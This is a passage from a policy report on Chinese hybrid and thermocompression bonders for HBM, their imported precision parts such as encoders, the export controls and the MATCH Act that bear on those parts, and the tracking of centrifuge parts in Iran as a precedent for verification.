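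The case study is unusually direct evidence because the supplier names both the part and the machine. However, it does not show who made the machine's motors, cameras or temperature controls.

Renishaw presents U-Precision's machines as an example of China making its own high-end equipment. A machine that is domestic in this sense can still depend on a British part. U-Precision designed and assembled the machines and kept most of the value in China, but it would have had to find another encoder if Britain had stopped the sales.

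U-Precision has since widened its range. Huaan Securities lists a hybrid bonder for whole wafers (the HB300), a related machine that bonds without copper contacts, and a machine that bonds individual dies to wafers (the UP-D2W-HB). U-Precision has reportedly claimed an alignment accuracy of 200 nanometres for its wafer hybrid bonders. Huaan lists no accuracy figure or orders for the die bonder, the machine that matters most for stacking tested memory dies.

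A die bonder from U-Precision would probably use the company's own stages, so keeping the encoders already in those stages would be natural. But U-Precision has better reasons for a redesign now than in 2020, when it could choose a foreign supplier with little fear of losing it.

### Piotech and whole-wafer bonding

The evidence of volume use is strongest for Piotech. Its Dione 300 passed a customer's tests in 2023 and won repeat orders. Huaan Securities calls it the first Chinese hybrid bonder in volume production. Piotech earned 64 million yuan from hybrid bonding equipment in 2023, with a gross margin of 51 per cent.

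The number of machines was probably small. Huaan Securities puts the price of a hybrid bonder at 2 to 2.5 million euros, or about 15 to 19 million yuan at the 2023 exchange rate, so 64 million yuan would pay for three or four machines. That price is for die bonders, and wafer bonders may cost more or less, but the revenue is unlikely to represent dozens of machines. By comparison, Besi took more than 100 orders for hybrid bonders from 2021 to 2024. The gap is wider in thermocompression, where ASMPT has more than 500 machines in use and received a new order for 19, according to Evertiq's *ASMPT secures orders for 19 TCB tools for AI chip production* (2025).

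The Dione 300 joins whole wafers rather than placing individual dies. Piotech sells one machine that cleans and activates the surfaces before die-to-wafer hybrid bonding and another that measures the alignment afterwards. A factory using these machines still needs a die bonder from another supplier.

A manufacturer can also stack memory by bonding whole wafers and cutting the finished stacks apart. The drawback is that it cannot leave out the faulty dies. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are randomly distributed, the share of 16-layer stacks in which every die works is:

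0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19%

If 99 per cent of the dies work, the share rises to 85 per cent. Spare circuits can rescue some stacks, and fewer fail when the stacks are shorter, but this method is still very wasteful when the memory wafers are poor. A die bonder lets the manufacturer test the dies first and stack only the good ones.

At least one Chinese company has planned to accept that trade-off. Huaan Securities reports that in 2024 Wuhan Xinxin invited bids for an HBM production line based on stacking several wafers, with 16 new tools and a capacity of at least 3,000 wafers a month. If the line works, a country could make some HBM without the die bonders that an agreement tracked. It would use wafer bonders instead, a kind of machine in which Piotech already has production experience. Wafer bonders also need precise stages, encoders and cameras, so a parts register could still cover them if governments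 wrote it broadly enough.

### Machines that claim 100 nanometres

Several smaller Chinese companies also make hybrid bonders. Xinhuilian shipped its first machine for bonding dies to wafers in November 2024. Qinghe Jingyuan has since launched the SAB 82CWW, which can bond either dies or whole wafers. Zhang Di, an investment analyst writing for the Chinese technology site Jiwei, gives the machine's accuracy as ±30 nanometres in alignment and ±100 nanometres after bonding, and its speed as up to 1,000 dies an hour with a single head.

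The two accuracy figures describe different moments. The machine lines up the marks to within 30 nanometres, then the surfaces meet and the die moves or bends a little. If the two errors are independent, and both figures use the same sigma level, bonding adds:

√(100² − 30²) ≈ 95 nanometres

On these figures, a better encoder or camera would hardly improve accuracy, because eliminating the alignment error would reduce the total error only from 100 to 95 nanometres. The designers would gain more from a head that holds the die flatter, a stage that stays steadier under load, or better temperature control. They could develop much of that themselves, although it would take a lot of testing.

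The ±100 nanometres nominally matches Besi's published accuracy, but 张 gives neither a sigma level nor test conditions for the Chinese machine.

Maiwei, a maker of solar-cell and chip equipment, describes its parts in more detail than most. It reportedly makes the air-bearing blocks, the flexure hinges and the combined coarse and fine stage in one of its wafer bonders. The stage reportedly measures steps smaller than 2 nanometres, which requires a very good position sensor, but Maiwei does not claim to make the sensor or the cameras. The parts it makes are mostly machined mechanical ones, which suits a company that already builds automated equipment. Encoders and sensors require different skills and much larger sales to pay for their development.

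### Why parts lists rarely become public

Naura and Piotech are listed companies, so they have to publish annual reports, which are useful for checking total purchases and dependence on a few suppliers. The reports are less useful for tracing an encoder, because Chinese companies often identify their largest suppliers only by a number, and a large toolmaker combines purchases for many kinds of machine. A company's replies to a stock exchange's questions can reveal more, as Yinguan's did about its sales, but the exchange usually asks about matters important to investors.

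Public evidence probably understates the number of imported parts in Chinese-assembled bonders, particularly in recent machines. Renishaw named U-Precision because a successful customer was good advertising, but a foreign supplier has less to gain from such publicity once its government begins to scrutinise sales to Chinese toolmakers. Chinese bonder makers may also not want to draw attention to suppliers they could lose. Their claims about their own parts are biased towards overstatement, because Chinese customers and officials reward companies for replacing imports.

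Inspectors could determine where the parts come from by opening a few machines. Until they do, it is unsafe to assume that every Chinese bonder contains foreign encoders, or that a machine with no named foreign supplier contains only Chinese parts.

### Whether Chinese parts last

For the main families of part, Chinese catalogues now list a domestic equivalent for almost every foreign part, if an equivalent only has to perform the same function. The domestic part may still wear out sooner, drift more between calibrations or vary more from one unit to the next. Neither the PrecisioNext releases nor the broker's report includes figures on how long Chinese bonders run between failures.

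The indirect evidence on reliability is mixed. 张 reports that some Chinese bonder makers say factories rarely buy the same model twice. The reason 张 gives is that toolmakers build small, customised batches, because Chinese manufacturers are still developing their bonding processes and makers of HBM, image sensors and CoWoS packages need different machines. Frequent breakdowns could also be a cause. Piotech, however, has received repeat orders, which are better evidence of reliability than advertised accuracy figures.

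张 also warns that packaging companies may develop their processes on foreign machines first and keep Chinese ones as a second source. That would also slow the improvement of the parts, because an encoder in a backup machine runs for fewer hours and its maker learns less about how it fails.

A short test can hide a serious problem. Suppose a bonder places 100 dies without a fault. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If one bad joint ruins a stack, 16-layer stacks would then succeed only 61 per cent of the time:

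0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 98 per cent of the stacks would succeed. The bonder would have to place about 3,000 dies without a fault to show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than this. At 500 to 1,000 dies an hour, that takes only three to six hours, so a toolmaker can easily run the test. It is harder to find out how the bonder performs after a year, when dust has settled on an encoder scale or a heater has gone through hundreds of thousands of cycles.

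Breakdowns that stop the machine without spoiling dies are less serious. Suppose a bonder has twenty important parts, each part fails once in ten years, and each repair takes two days. The bonder loses four days a year. If domestic parts fail five times as often, it loses twenty days, and yearly output falls by about 4 per cent. A company competing on cost would dislike that, but a government determined to make AI chips could make up the loss by buying one extra bonder for every twenty or so and keeping more spares.

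A domestic part that drifts without warning could be much worse than one that stops working. If an encoder's readings slowly drifted by a micrometre, a thermocompression bonder might damage thousands of stacks before anyone noticed. A factory can guard against this by measuring some finished joints and recalibrating more often, though both take time. Imported parts may therefore save a Chinese factory money and trouble without being essential to production.

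### Localization rates for tools and for parts

The localization rate for chipmaking equipment is the share of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases that comes from Chinese suppliers. It rose from 8 per cent in 2021 to 23.2 per cent in 2025 and should reach 39 per cent by 2030, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. The forecast implies slightly slower growth, at about 3.2 percentage points a year compared with 3.8 between 2021 and 2025.

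These figures count whole tools, not the parts inside them, and combine very different machines. Yole Group finds rapid substitution in etching, film deposition, polishing and wafer thinning, slower progress in inspection and measurement, and a long-term problem in lithography. It gives no separate figure for bonders.

The localization rate was much lower for HBM. In March 2025, Huaan Securities put it below 5 per cent for the key equipment in the HBM supply chain. That August, PrecisioNext described Chinese CoWoS production as entirely reliant on imported equipment. PrecisioNext was trying to sell a replacement, so Huaan's estimate is probably more reliable, though both claims are now more than a year old.

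Evidence on parts is thinner. In April 2026, the Chinese broker CITIC Securities judged that the share of key chip-tool components made in China was relatively low overall, and that China was still at an early stage of replacing imported high-end components, according to GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026). CITIC was recommending the sector to investors, and a low domestic share supports the case for future growth. The published summary contains no percentages and does not cover bonder parts separately.

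The two kinds of rate would differ by seven percentage points if, for example, parts made up half the price of every Chinese tool and 60 per cent of those parts, by value, were imported. Imports would then account for 30 per cent of each tool's price. The tool rate would still be 23.2 per cent, but only 16.2 per cent of the factories' total spending would remain with Chinese toolmakers and their domestic suppliers.

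Even an accurate localization rate for parts could mislead inspectors if it measured the parts by value. Ten encoders at an assumed $2,000 each would make up 1 per cent of the price of a $2 million hybrid bonder. If every other part were Chinese, the rate would be close to 100 per cent, but the machine could not run without the imported encoders.

### RoboTechnik's purchase of ficonTEC

A company can also acquire precision assembly skill by buying a foreign toolmaker. RoboTechnik, a Suzhou maker of automation equipment for solar-cell factories, completed its purchase of Germany's ficonTEC in May 2025. ficonTEC's machines assemble and test photonic devices, which carry signals as light. They place dies, align optical fibres and test whole wafers. Orient Securities, RoboTechnik's financial adviser on the deal, lists Intel, Nvidia, Broadcom and Huawei among ficonTEC's customers in its *独立财务顾问报告*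 (2025).

FiconTEC was already under Chinese control before the purchase, with a Chinese holding company owning 93 per cent of it. RoboTechnik, which had first invested in 2020, held 19 per cent of that holding company, and Chinese investment funds held the rest. In the deal, worth about 1.01 billion yuan, RoboTechnik bought out the funds and acquired the remaining 7 per cent of ficonTEC from the German company ELAS.

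The appraisal behind the price valued ficonTEC at 160 million euros, about a hundred times the 1.6 million euros of equity in its accounts. The buyer was paying mainly for things that barely appear in accounts, such as software, customers, experienced engineers and expected growth. ficonTEC has developed its process-control software for more than twenty years. Its co-founder and chief executive, Torsten Vahrenkamp, joined RoboTechnik's board in September 2025, which should help keep that experience in the group.

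Much of this skill is relevant to a bonder, because ficonTEC's engineers know how to combine stages, cameras and software into a machine that places small parts very accurately. RoboTechnik advertises linear movement accurate to 5 nanometres and rotation accurate to 2 arcseconds (1/1,800 of a degree). These figures are impressive for motion, but they are not placement accuracies. On a die 10 millimetres square, a rotation error of 2 arcseconds moves each corner by about 70 nanometres, which is most of the total error that Besi allows for hybrid bonding.

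A photonic assembly machine can also send light through the parts as it moves them, and stop where the most light gets through. A memory die gives no such signal during placement, so the bonder has to rely on the die's alignment marks. An HBM bonder must also work faster than many photonics machines and, for thermocompression, control a head that heats rapidly. ficonTEC's designs would give a Chinese bonder project a good start, but its engineers would still have much to develop.

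The group still depends on European parts after the purchase. RoboTechnik buys the materials and components for its photonics machines mainly from suppliers in Germany and Estonia, and warns investors about long delivery times and strict qualification for critical precision parts. It is also qualifying more suppliers of motion systems, cameras and precision parts to expand production. If any of these new suppliers are Chinese, ficonTEC's engineers could help them improve by testing their parts against the European ones the engineers already know, and this feedback could help a Chinese encoder maker more than a set of foreign drawings would.

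Foreign ownership of this kind makes sales records harder for inspectors to interpret. When a German company sells an encoder to ficonTEC in Germany, the encoder crosses no border and the buyer has an ordinary use for it. The encoder may later go to China inside a finished machine, or it may stay in Germany while engineers there help design a bonder that a factory in Suzhou will build with other parts. A register could follow the encoder in the first case if ficonTEC reported which parts went into each machine, but in the second case no tracked part would move.

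## Export controls on the parts of chipmaking tools

Export controls give governments some say over who buys machine parts, and some record of the sales. The seller usually needs a government licence before shipping a certain product to a certain country or buyer. American and allied rules require licences for many chipmaking machines. The rules cover few of the parts in a bonder, and mainly when an American company sells to a Chinese toolmaker that the US government has named. A bill before the US Congress in December 2026 would extend the rules to most of the foreign parts that Chinese toolmakers buy.

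### Five legal routes

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. The latest major revision, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024. The government has made no substantive update to its chip and chip-tool controls since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

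The simplest way to control exports of a part is to add it to the Commerce Control List, which describes products by function and performance. Entry 3B001, for example, covers advanced chipmaking equipment, and a seller needs a licence to send that equipment anywhere in China.

A part can also fall under the entry for the machine it fits, because 3B001 includes components "specially designed" for the listed equipment. The American definition covers almost any part made for a listed machine, then excludes the many that have an equivalent, with the same function, performance and fit, already in production for unlisted machines. A catalogue encoder that fits both a listed etching tool and an ordinary measuring microscope would normally need no licence, but a version with a housing made only for the etching tool might need one.

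The Entity List restricts sales by buyer instead of by product. An American company needs a licence to sell a listed buyer anything the regulations cover, however ordinary. BIS added Naura and Piotech to the list in December 2024.

End-use rules also require a licence for an unlisted part if the seller knows it will help a Chinese plant make advanced chips. Since a seller can claim not to have known, BIS publishes warning signs called red flags, and added eight in the December 2024 rule.

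The fifth route covers goods made outside the United States. American controls ordinarily apply to a foreign product shipped to China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, so a $2 million bonder could contain nearly $500,000 of such content and remain exempt. The much stricter foreign direct product rules of 2024 apply to a covered type of tool if it contains any American content or even one chip made with American equipment, as McGuire (2025) explained to a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation*. Almost every machine with an electronic controller contains such a chip.

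### Which routes reach a bonder

Entry 3B991 of the Commerce Control List has long covered some die bonders. It applies to computer-controlled machines that bond "hybrid integrated circuits", have a stage that travels more than 37.5 millimetres each way, and are accurate to finer than 10 micrometres. A hybrid integrated circuit is a package that combines at least one bare chip with other components, and the term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. Most of the bonders described earlier would meet these criteria, but the entry is for less sensitive equipment, and an American maker does not need a licence under it to sell to most buyers in China.

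The stricter entries cover etching, deposition, lithography and other work on wafers, and do not appear to include die bonders. If they don't, the "specially designed" route does little to control bonder parts either, because it depends on the machine being on a strict list. The December 2024 rule restricted sales of certain HBM to China, yet a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can generally still buy a machine for stacking it.

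End-use rules could close part of this gap, but BIS wrote them mainly for wafer processing. The rule on chip plants leaves out packaging steps that do not raise a chip's technology level. The rule on toolmakers covers "front-end" equipment, which works on chips while they are still part of a wafer. One could argue either way about whether a hybrid bonder that places dies on a wafer is front-end equipment.

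| Route | Bonders | Parts of bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | An old entry, with no licence needed for most Chinese buyers | Some machine-tool encoders and infrared sensors |
| Specially designed component | – | Little effect while bonders are not on a strict list |
| Named buyer | Any American machine | Any American part |
| End use | Unclear for packaging | Mainly parts for wafer-processing tools |
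| Foreign-made goods | Some machines bound for named chip plants | Little effect |

The foreign-made route exempts goods from 33 allied countries, including Germany, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The main encoder makers and the stage maker ETEL are in exempt countries. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel are not exempt. Hanmi makes its bonders in South Korea, and Besi assembles many of its machines in Malaysia. A bonder from either country may therefore need an American licence if it is going to one of the advanced Chinese plants BIS has named, while a German encoder going to a Chinese bonder maker does not need one.

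### The threshold for linear encoders

Encoders do appear on an international control list. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan but not China, that agree on a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its category 2, on materials processing, covers linear position feedback units that are "specially designed" for machine tools and more accurate than:

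limit in nanometres = 800 + 600 × (length in millimetres ÷ 1,000)

The American and EU lists use the same formula, which sets a limit of 1,400 nanometres for a scale one metre long. HEIDENHAIN's ±1 micrometre grade is more accurate than that, so a one-metre encoder of this grade made for a machine tool would need a licence for China. At 300 millimetres, a more likely length for a bonder, the limit falls to 980 nanometres, and the same grade is not quite accurate enough to meet it. The limit equals 1 micrometre at a length of about 333 millimetres.

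The formula uses the accuracy of the whole scale and leaves out interpolation error, which usually matters more in a bonder. It therefore treats HEIDENHAIN's LIP 200 and the much coarser LIDA 400 alike.

A separate entry covers measuring systems that contain a laser, but only those with a resolution of 0.2 nanometres or finer and an uncertainty within about 1.75 nanometres over 300 millimetres. That uncertainty limit is hundreds of times stricter than HEIDENHAIN's accuracy grades.

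A bonder is not a machine tool, because it does not cut or grind material. Its maker can usually buy a general-purpose encoder that falls outside the entry. To control encoders for bonders, governments would have to write a new entry, probably based on interpolation error and on whether the unit measures several directions at once, as HEIDENHAIN's Dplus does.

### Japanese, Dutch, German and British rules

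In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, mostly for cleaning, coating, etching and patterning wafers. The Netherlands followed that September with national controls on some lithography and deposition machines, and later extended them to more lithography machines and some measuring equipment. These measures were not aimed at die bonders, even though the bonder maker Besi is Dutch.

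Germany applies the common EU export control list, and Britain has a similar list of its own. Both added national controls in 2024, mainly on quantum computers and certain advanced chip technologies. Britain also extended its military end-use controls to China in 2022. Renishaw would need a licence if it knew that an encoder was for Chinese military equipment, but would not normally need one if the encoder was for a commercial bonder.

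According to McGuire, the allies restrict only components specially designed for tools that they control for export to anywhere in China. They have no equivalent of the American ban on supplying most Chinese toolmakers.

### McGuire's case for allied controls

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had worked on export policy at the White House and the State Department. He testified to the subcommittee in November 2025 that Chinese toolmakers had kept buying parts from suppliers in allied countries, and that this had significantly weakened the American controls. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking tools, and toolmakers often design machines to take competing parts from several vendors. A Chinese toolmaker that loses its American supplier can then turn to a Japanese one.

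This is plausible for bonders, whose makers can also switch encoder suppliers. However, the sales figures McGuire quotes are for complete machines. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 per cent. The restricted customers' share of that total at least doubled. The testimony contains no such figures for parts, so how much allied parts have helped Chinese toolmakers is a matter of judgement.

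McGuire recommends suspending the exemption for the 33 countries and restoring it for each country that matches American controls. The United States used the same approach in 2022 to build its coalition on exports to Russia. He would also apply the strictest foreign-made rule to every Chinese toolmaker, which would block parts from allied countries.

Others have proposed a more selective approach. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called on the government to assess which components are chokepoints. For bonders, that assessment should come before any new controls, because a rule that treated linear motors the same as multi-axis encoders would burden many sellers and achieve little.

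### Whether controls speed up substitution

One objection to unilateral controls is that sales move to another country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control* accepts this point and uses it to argue for joint controls. If one supplier leaves the market and another expands, China still gets the tools and components, and American companies lose the business. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that even allies that share the long-term concern hesitate to move first, because none wants to give up the Chinese market alone.

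The second objection applies even when every supplier adopts the controls. When imports stop, Chinese toolmakers have to buy from domestic parts makers, which gain revenue and learn how their products fail. ChinaTalk says tighter rules could speed up the use of Chinese etching and deposition tools, which it judges to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips. It also expects Chinese companies, and unauthorised vendors working from leaked designs, to supply substitutes for some spare parts. It still finds the substitution argument weak overall, and thinks that losing ASML's lithography machines could set Chinese advanced chipmaking back by years.

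It is hard to measure how much of the Chinese effort the controls have caused. CNAS writes that the controls intensified the effort, but that China still could not make advanced chips at scale in April 2026. BIS notes that Chinese leaders have wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway.

The objection is stronger for bonder parts than for lithography. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to produce technology at the level of the company's most advanced machines. If a ban halved that time, it would still gain at least five years. China might need only three to five years to produce a good linear encoder, so a ban that halved that time would gain about two.

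A ban could also weaken a later AI agreement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese companies would need six years to make a good enough encoder if imports continue, but only three if they stop. A ban that starts now would hold back Chinese bonder makers for up to three years. If governments signed an AI agreement in the fourth year, tracking foreign encoders would be almost useless, because Chinese bonders would no longer need them. Without the ban, they would still need them for another two years. Governments therefore have to choose between slowing production now and keeping a means of verification for later.

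Stockpiling reduces the gain further. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Encoders are far easier to stockpile, because at the prices assumed earlier a full set costs about 1 per cent as much as the hybrid bonder it goes into.

### The MATCH Act in 2026

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 2 April 2026. The bill would give allied countries 150 days to match American controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their exports. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, argued that allied companies were filling the gap left by American tools.

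The bill covered components as well as machines. A component qualified if American agencies found that China and the other "countries of concern" did not make it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The bill also named 15 Chinese companies that warranted comprehensive controls, including Naura and Piotech but not PrecisioNext or U-Precision.

Later in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). This version added a list of components that the agencies should consider: electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, and certain radio-frequency generators, impedance matching networks, optics and lasers. In June, the sponsor used the same list when he proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives'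 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Bill of 2 April | Committee text | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Policy on licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese companies named in the opening section | 15 | None | None |
| Kinds of component suggested | None | 6 | 6 |

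Under a presumption of denial, officials normally refuse a licence but can approve one for a good reason. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an amendment also removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. The June text no longer names the tools that make vertical connections through silicon, which were the April bill's closest link to HBM, but it still covers any that fall under 3B001.

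In July, Senate leaders planned to include the MATCH Act and two AI chip bills in their version of the defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Chinese government condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's version had stalled (MeriTalk).

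The measure advanced again on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed and that they expected to publish the combined text within days. The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December.

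Allied governments still objected. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through discussion, not have them imposed, and the Dutch government called the bill unacceptable overreach, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Both December reports put the allies' deadline at 150 days, not the 240 in the June amendment, so it may have changed again in the negotiations.

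### What the bill would mean for packaging tools

The six suggested components are mostly parts of machines that process wafers. An electrostatic chuck holds a wafer by electrical attraction, often in a vacuum chamber. Radio-frequency generators and matching networks supply power to the plasma that etches or coats the wafer. Deep ultraviolet light sources are used in lithography machines. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names three makers of lithography machines, ASML, Nikon and Canon, as primary targets of the bill.

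The list omits pulse heaters, air-bearing stages, piezoelectric fine stages, motion controllers and encoders. "Optics" might include the lenses of an alignment camera, and "lasers" might include the light source in some encoders. The list only gives examples, so the agencies could add bonder parts to it, but nothing in the text points them towards packaging.

The legal test for a component is also a poor fit because it compares Chinese products with the best American and allied ones, not with what a machine needs. The agencies could decide that China has no equal to HEIDENHAIN's finest encoders and control them, even though a thermocompression bonder would work with much coarser ones. But Yinguan's stages might already be good enough and numerous enough to keep foreign stages off the list.

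A different clause would affect bonder parts far more. The June amendment restricts sales to any facility of a Chinese producer of chipmaking equipment. The restriction covers nearly all goods subject to American export rules, whether or not they are on the component list. The amendment does not define chipmaking equipment, but if the term includes bonders, the clause would cover encoders, motors and cameras that PrecisioNext buys from abroad.

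The clause applies most clearly to parts that contain electronics. The definition of goods subject to American export controls includes any foreign product with a chip made using American technology, which probably covers most scanning heads, cameras and motion controllers. A steel scale, magnet track or ceramic heater contains no chips, so the government would have to show another American link, such as the technology the supplier used to make the part.

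Indirect sales are another weakness. A Chinese stage maker that supplies many industries might not count as a producer of chipmaking equipment, and it could buy German encoders and fit them to its stages. Selling those stages to a bonder maker inside China would still require permission, but foreign officials would be unlikely to notice the sale. The April bill dealt with some of these cases by covering affiliates, joint ventures and research partners of Chinese toolmakers, but the June definition omits them.

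For toolmakers, the June definition covers any facility whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the facility is outside China. Read literally, it could apply to ficonTEC's plant in Germany, which the Chinese company RoboTechnik owns, if ficonTEC's assembly machines count as chipmaking equipment. Germany would then face pressure to require a license for the sale of a German encoder to a German factory, and it seems unlikely to agree.

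### Refusing a sale and recording it

A government can require a licence without intending to refuse it. An American licence application lists the product, its quantity and value, the companies that will handle it, the final user and the stated use. BIS can also send officials to check that the goods reached that user. EU law requires exporters of controlled goods to keep records for five years, the same period as American law. The EU records must show the product, the quantity, the recipient and, if known, the final user.

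These records are a useful start, but inspectors could not use them to track a part. They do not have to include serial numbers, and they often end with the first factory that receives the part. Governments also keep most of them confidential, so a Chinese or neutral inspector could not compare German sales with Japanese ones. For an unlicensed encoder, the only public record is usually a customs declaration, filed under a code that covers many other measuring instruments. The encoder maker knows more than any government because it has the order, the test certificate and often later repair requests.

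A presumption of denial would add little to these records. Buyers who expect a refusal have no reason to apply, and some will turn to intermediaries who hide the final user. A licence that officials nearly always grant would produce better information and give Chinese toolmakers less reason to replace the part. But those toolmakers would keep receiving good parts, which would undermine any effort to slow chip production.

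The December package combines restrictions with monitoring. The MATCH Act mainly restricts equipment, while the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal. Negotiators also moved the MATCH Act's servicing rules closer to monitoring. Instead of facing an outright ban, companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

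The June amendment defines servicing to include calibration, repair, remote diagnosis and software updates. If governments applied such a rule to bonders, they would have a record of the date, location and reason for each approved visit. Motion controllers could produce similar records if their makers sold licences that expire every year. But under the December 2024 rule, a software key falls under the same kind of control as the product it unlocks, so BIS would first have to place export controls on the motion controllers themselves.

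## Tracking of machine parts in Iran and Russia

An export licence records where a seller expects a part to go. Finding out where it went is much harder, especially in a country that can assemble the finished machine itself. Outsiders have tried to trace centrifuge parts in Iran, which cooperated for about five years, and parts for metal-cutting machines in Russia, which did not cooperate.

### The centrifuge parts that mattered

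A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by raising the share of uranium-235, the form that reactors and nuclear weapons use. Uranium gas enters a tall, thin-walled rotor that spins very fast, and the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them in groups called cascades.

The pumps, valves and motor drives in a centrifuge plant have many other uses, but the rotor has almost none. In the IR-1, Iran's most common model in 2021, the rotor is about 1.8 metres long and has four aluminium tubes joined by three bellows, which are flexible rings made of a very strong steel, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The roughly 6,000 IR-1s Iran was running in August 2021 therefore contained about 24,000 tubes and 18,000 bellows. Several newer models have carbon-fibre tubes.

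By 2015 Iran was making both parts itself, so a ban on importing finished rotors would have achieved little. Negotiators needed a way to count the parts inside Iran.

### Counting rotors under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six governments and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, which is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, required Iran to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows in the country, including those already inside centrifuges. Iran then had to report every change. Inspectors could count and number the parts and track them with seals and cameras.

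Iran also had to declare the machines and moulds that it used to make the tubes and bellows, and let the IAEA monitor them continuously. Inspectors could then check a simple sum:

tubes at the start + tubes made − tubes scrapped = tubes now in centrifuges and in storage

If the right-hand side was smaller than the left, some tubes had gone elsewhere. Without the cameras on the production machines, Iran could have balanced the two sides by reporting fewer tubes than it made.

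The deal also delayed newer centrifuge models by restricting their rotors. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, but without rotors until the end of the tenth year. By then it could have built up as many as 800 nearly complete machines that could not enrich uranium. This is probably the closest precedent for a second-tier chokepoint in an arms agreement, although Iran could make rotors itself.

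The monitoring produced information that no sales record would have contained. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, Iran originally described the rotor of its advanced IR-6 centrifuge as entirely carbon fibre, but in January 2021 inspectors verified that Iran had made metal bellows for that model.

### What inspectors lost after February 2021

The monitoring of tubes and bellows was supposed to last 20 years. In a letter dated 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would end the deal's transparency measures, including those on centrifuge parts, from 23 February. An IAEA report circulated by the UN Security Council (2021) lists these measures.

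Iran at first agreed to keep the cameras running and hand over the recordings later. That arrangement lapsed on 24 June, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). The same month, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel hit the parts workshop at Karaj. SpaceWar reported that it destroyed one IAEA camera and badly damaged another. Iran removed all four cameras there, and the footage from the destroyed one was still missing early the next year, according to Sawt Beirut International.

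Iran let the IAEA reinstall cameras at its centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj in December 2021, but soon moved the work elsewhere. On 19 January 2022, it told the agency it would make tubes and bellows at Isfahan, and inspectors installed cameras there five days later (Murphy, 2022, *Iran Moves Centrifuge Parts Production Out Of Disputed Workshop, IAEA Says*). They also sealed the machines still at Karaj. Iran later took those machines to Natanz, where a new workshop started on 13 April (The Media Line, *Iran Operating Centrifuge Parts Workshop at Natanz, IAEA Says*).

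The seals turned out to be more useful than the cameras, because an inspector can check a seal in a single visit but cannot use a recording until the host country hands it over. While the machines at Natanz were still under seal, inspectors could tell that nobody was running them. At Isfahan they could not even confirm that production had begun, because Iran was keeping the cameras' memory cards until the deal resumed, according to Crisis Group.

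Iran later removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal. Frazier (2024) told the Security Council in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* that by 2024 the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, meaning its record had a gap it could not fill.

The size of the gap depends on how fast Iran was building centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) estimated that one site could assemble between a few hundred and several hundred a year. If Iran made 300 a year, it would have made about 1,300 between February 2021 and June 2025. In a November 2024 letter, British, French and German diplomats put the number higher, complaining of thousands of advanced centrifuges made and stored without monitoring.

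Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and counted centrifuges as Iran installed them. In November 2024, they confirmed 18 newly installed cascades at Natanz. They could not count the centrifuges that Iran kept in storage or might have sent to a secret plant. A new inventory would not have solved this problem, because Iran could have declared any number and inspectors would have had nothing to compare it with.

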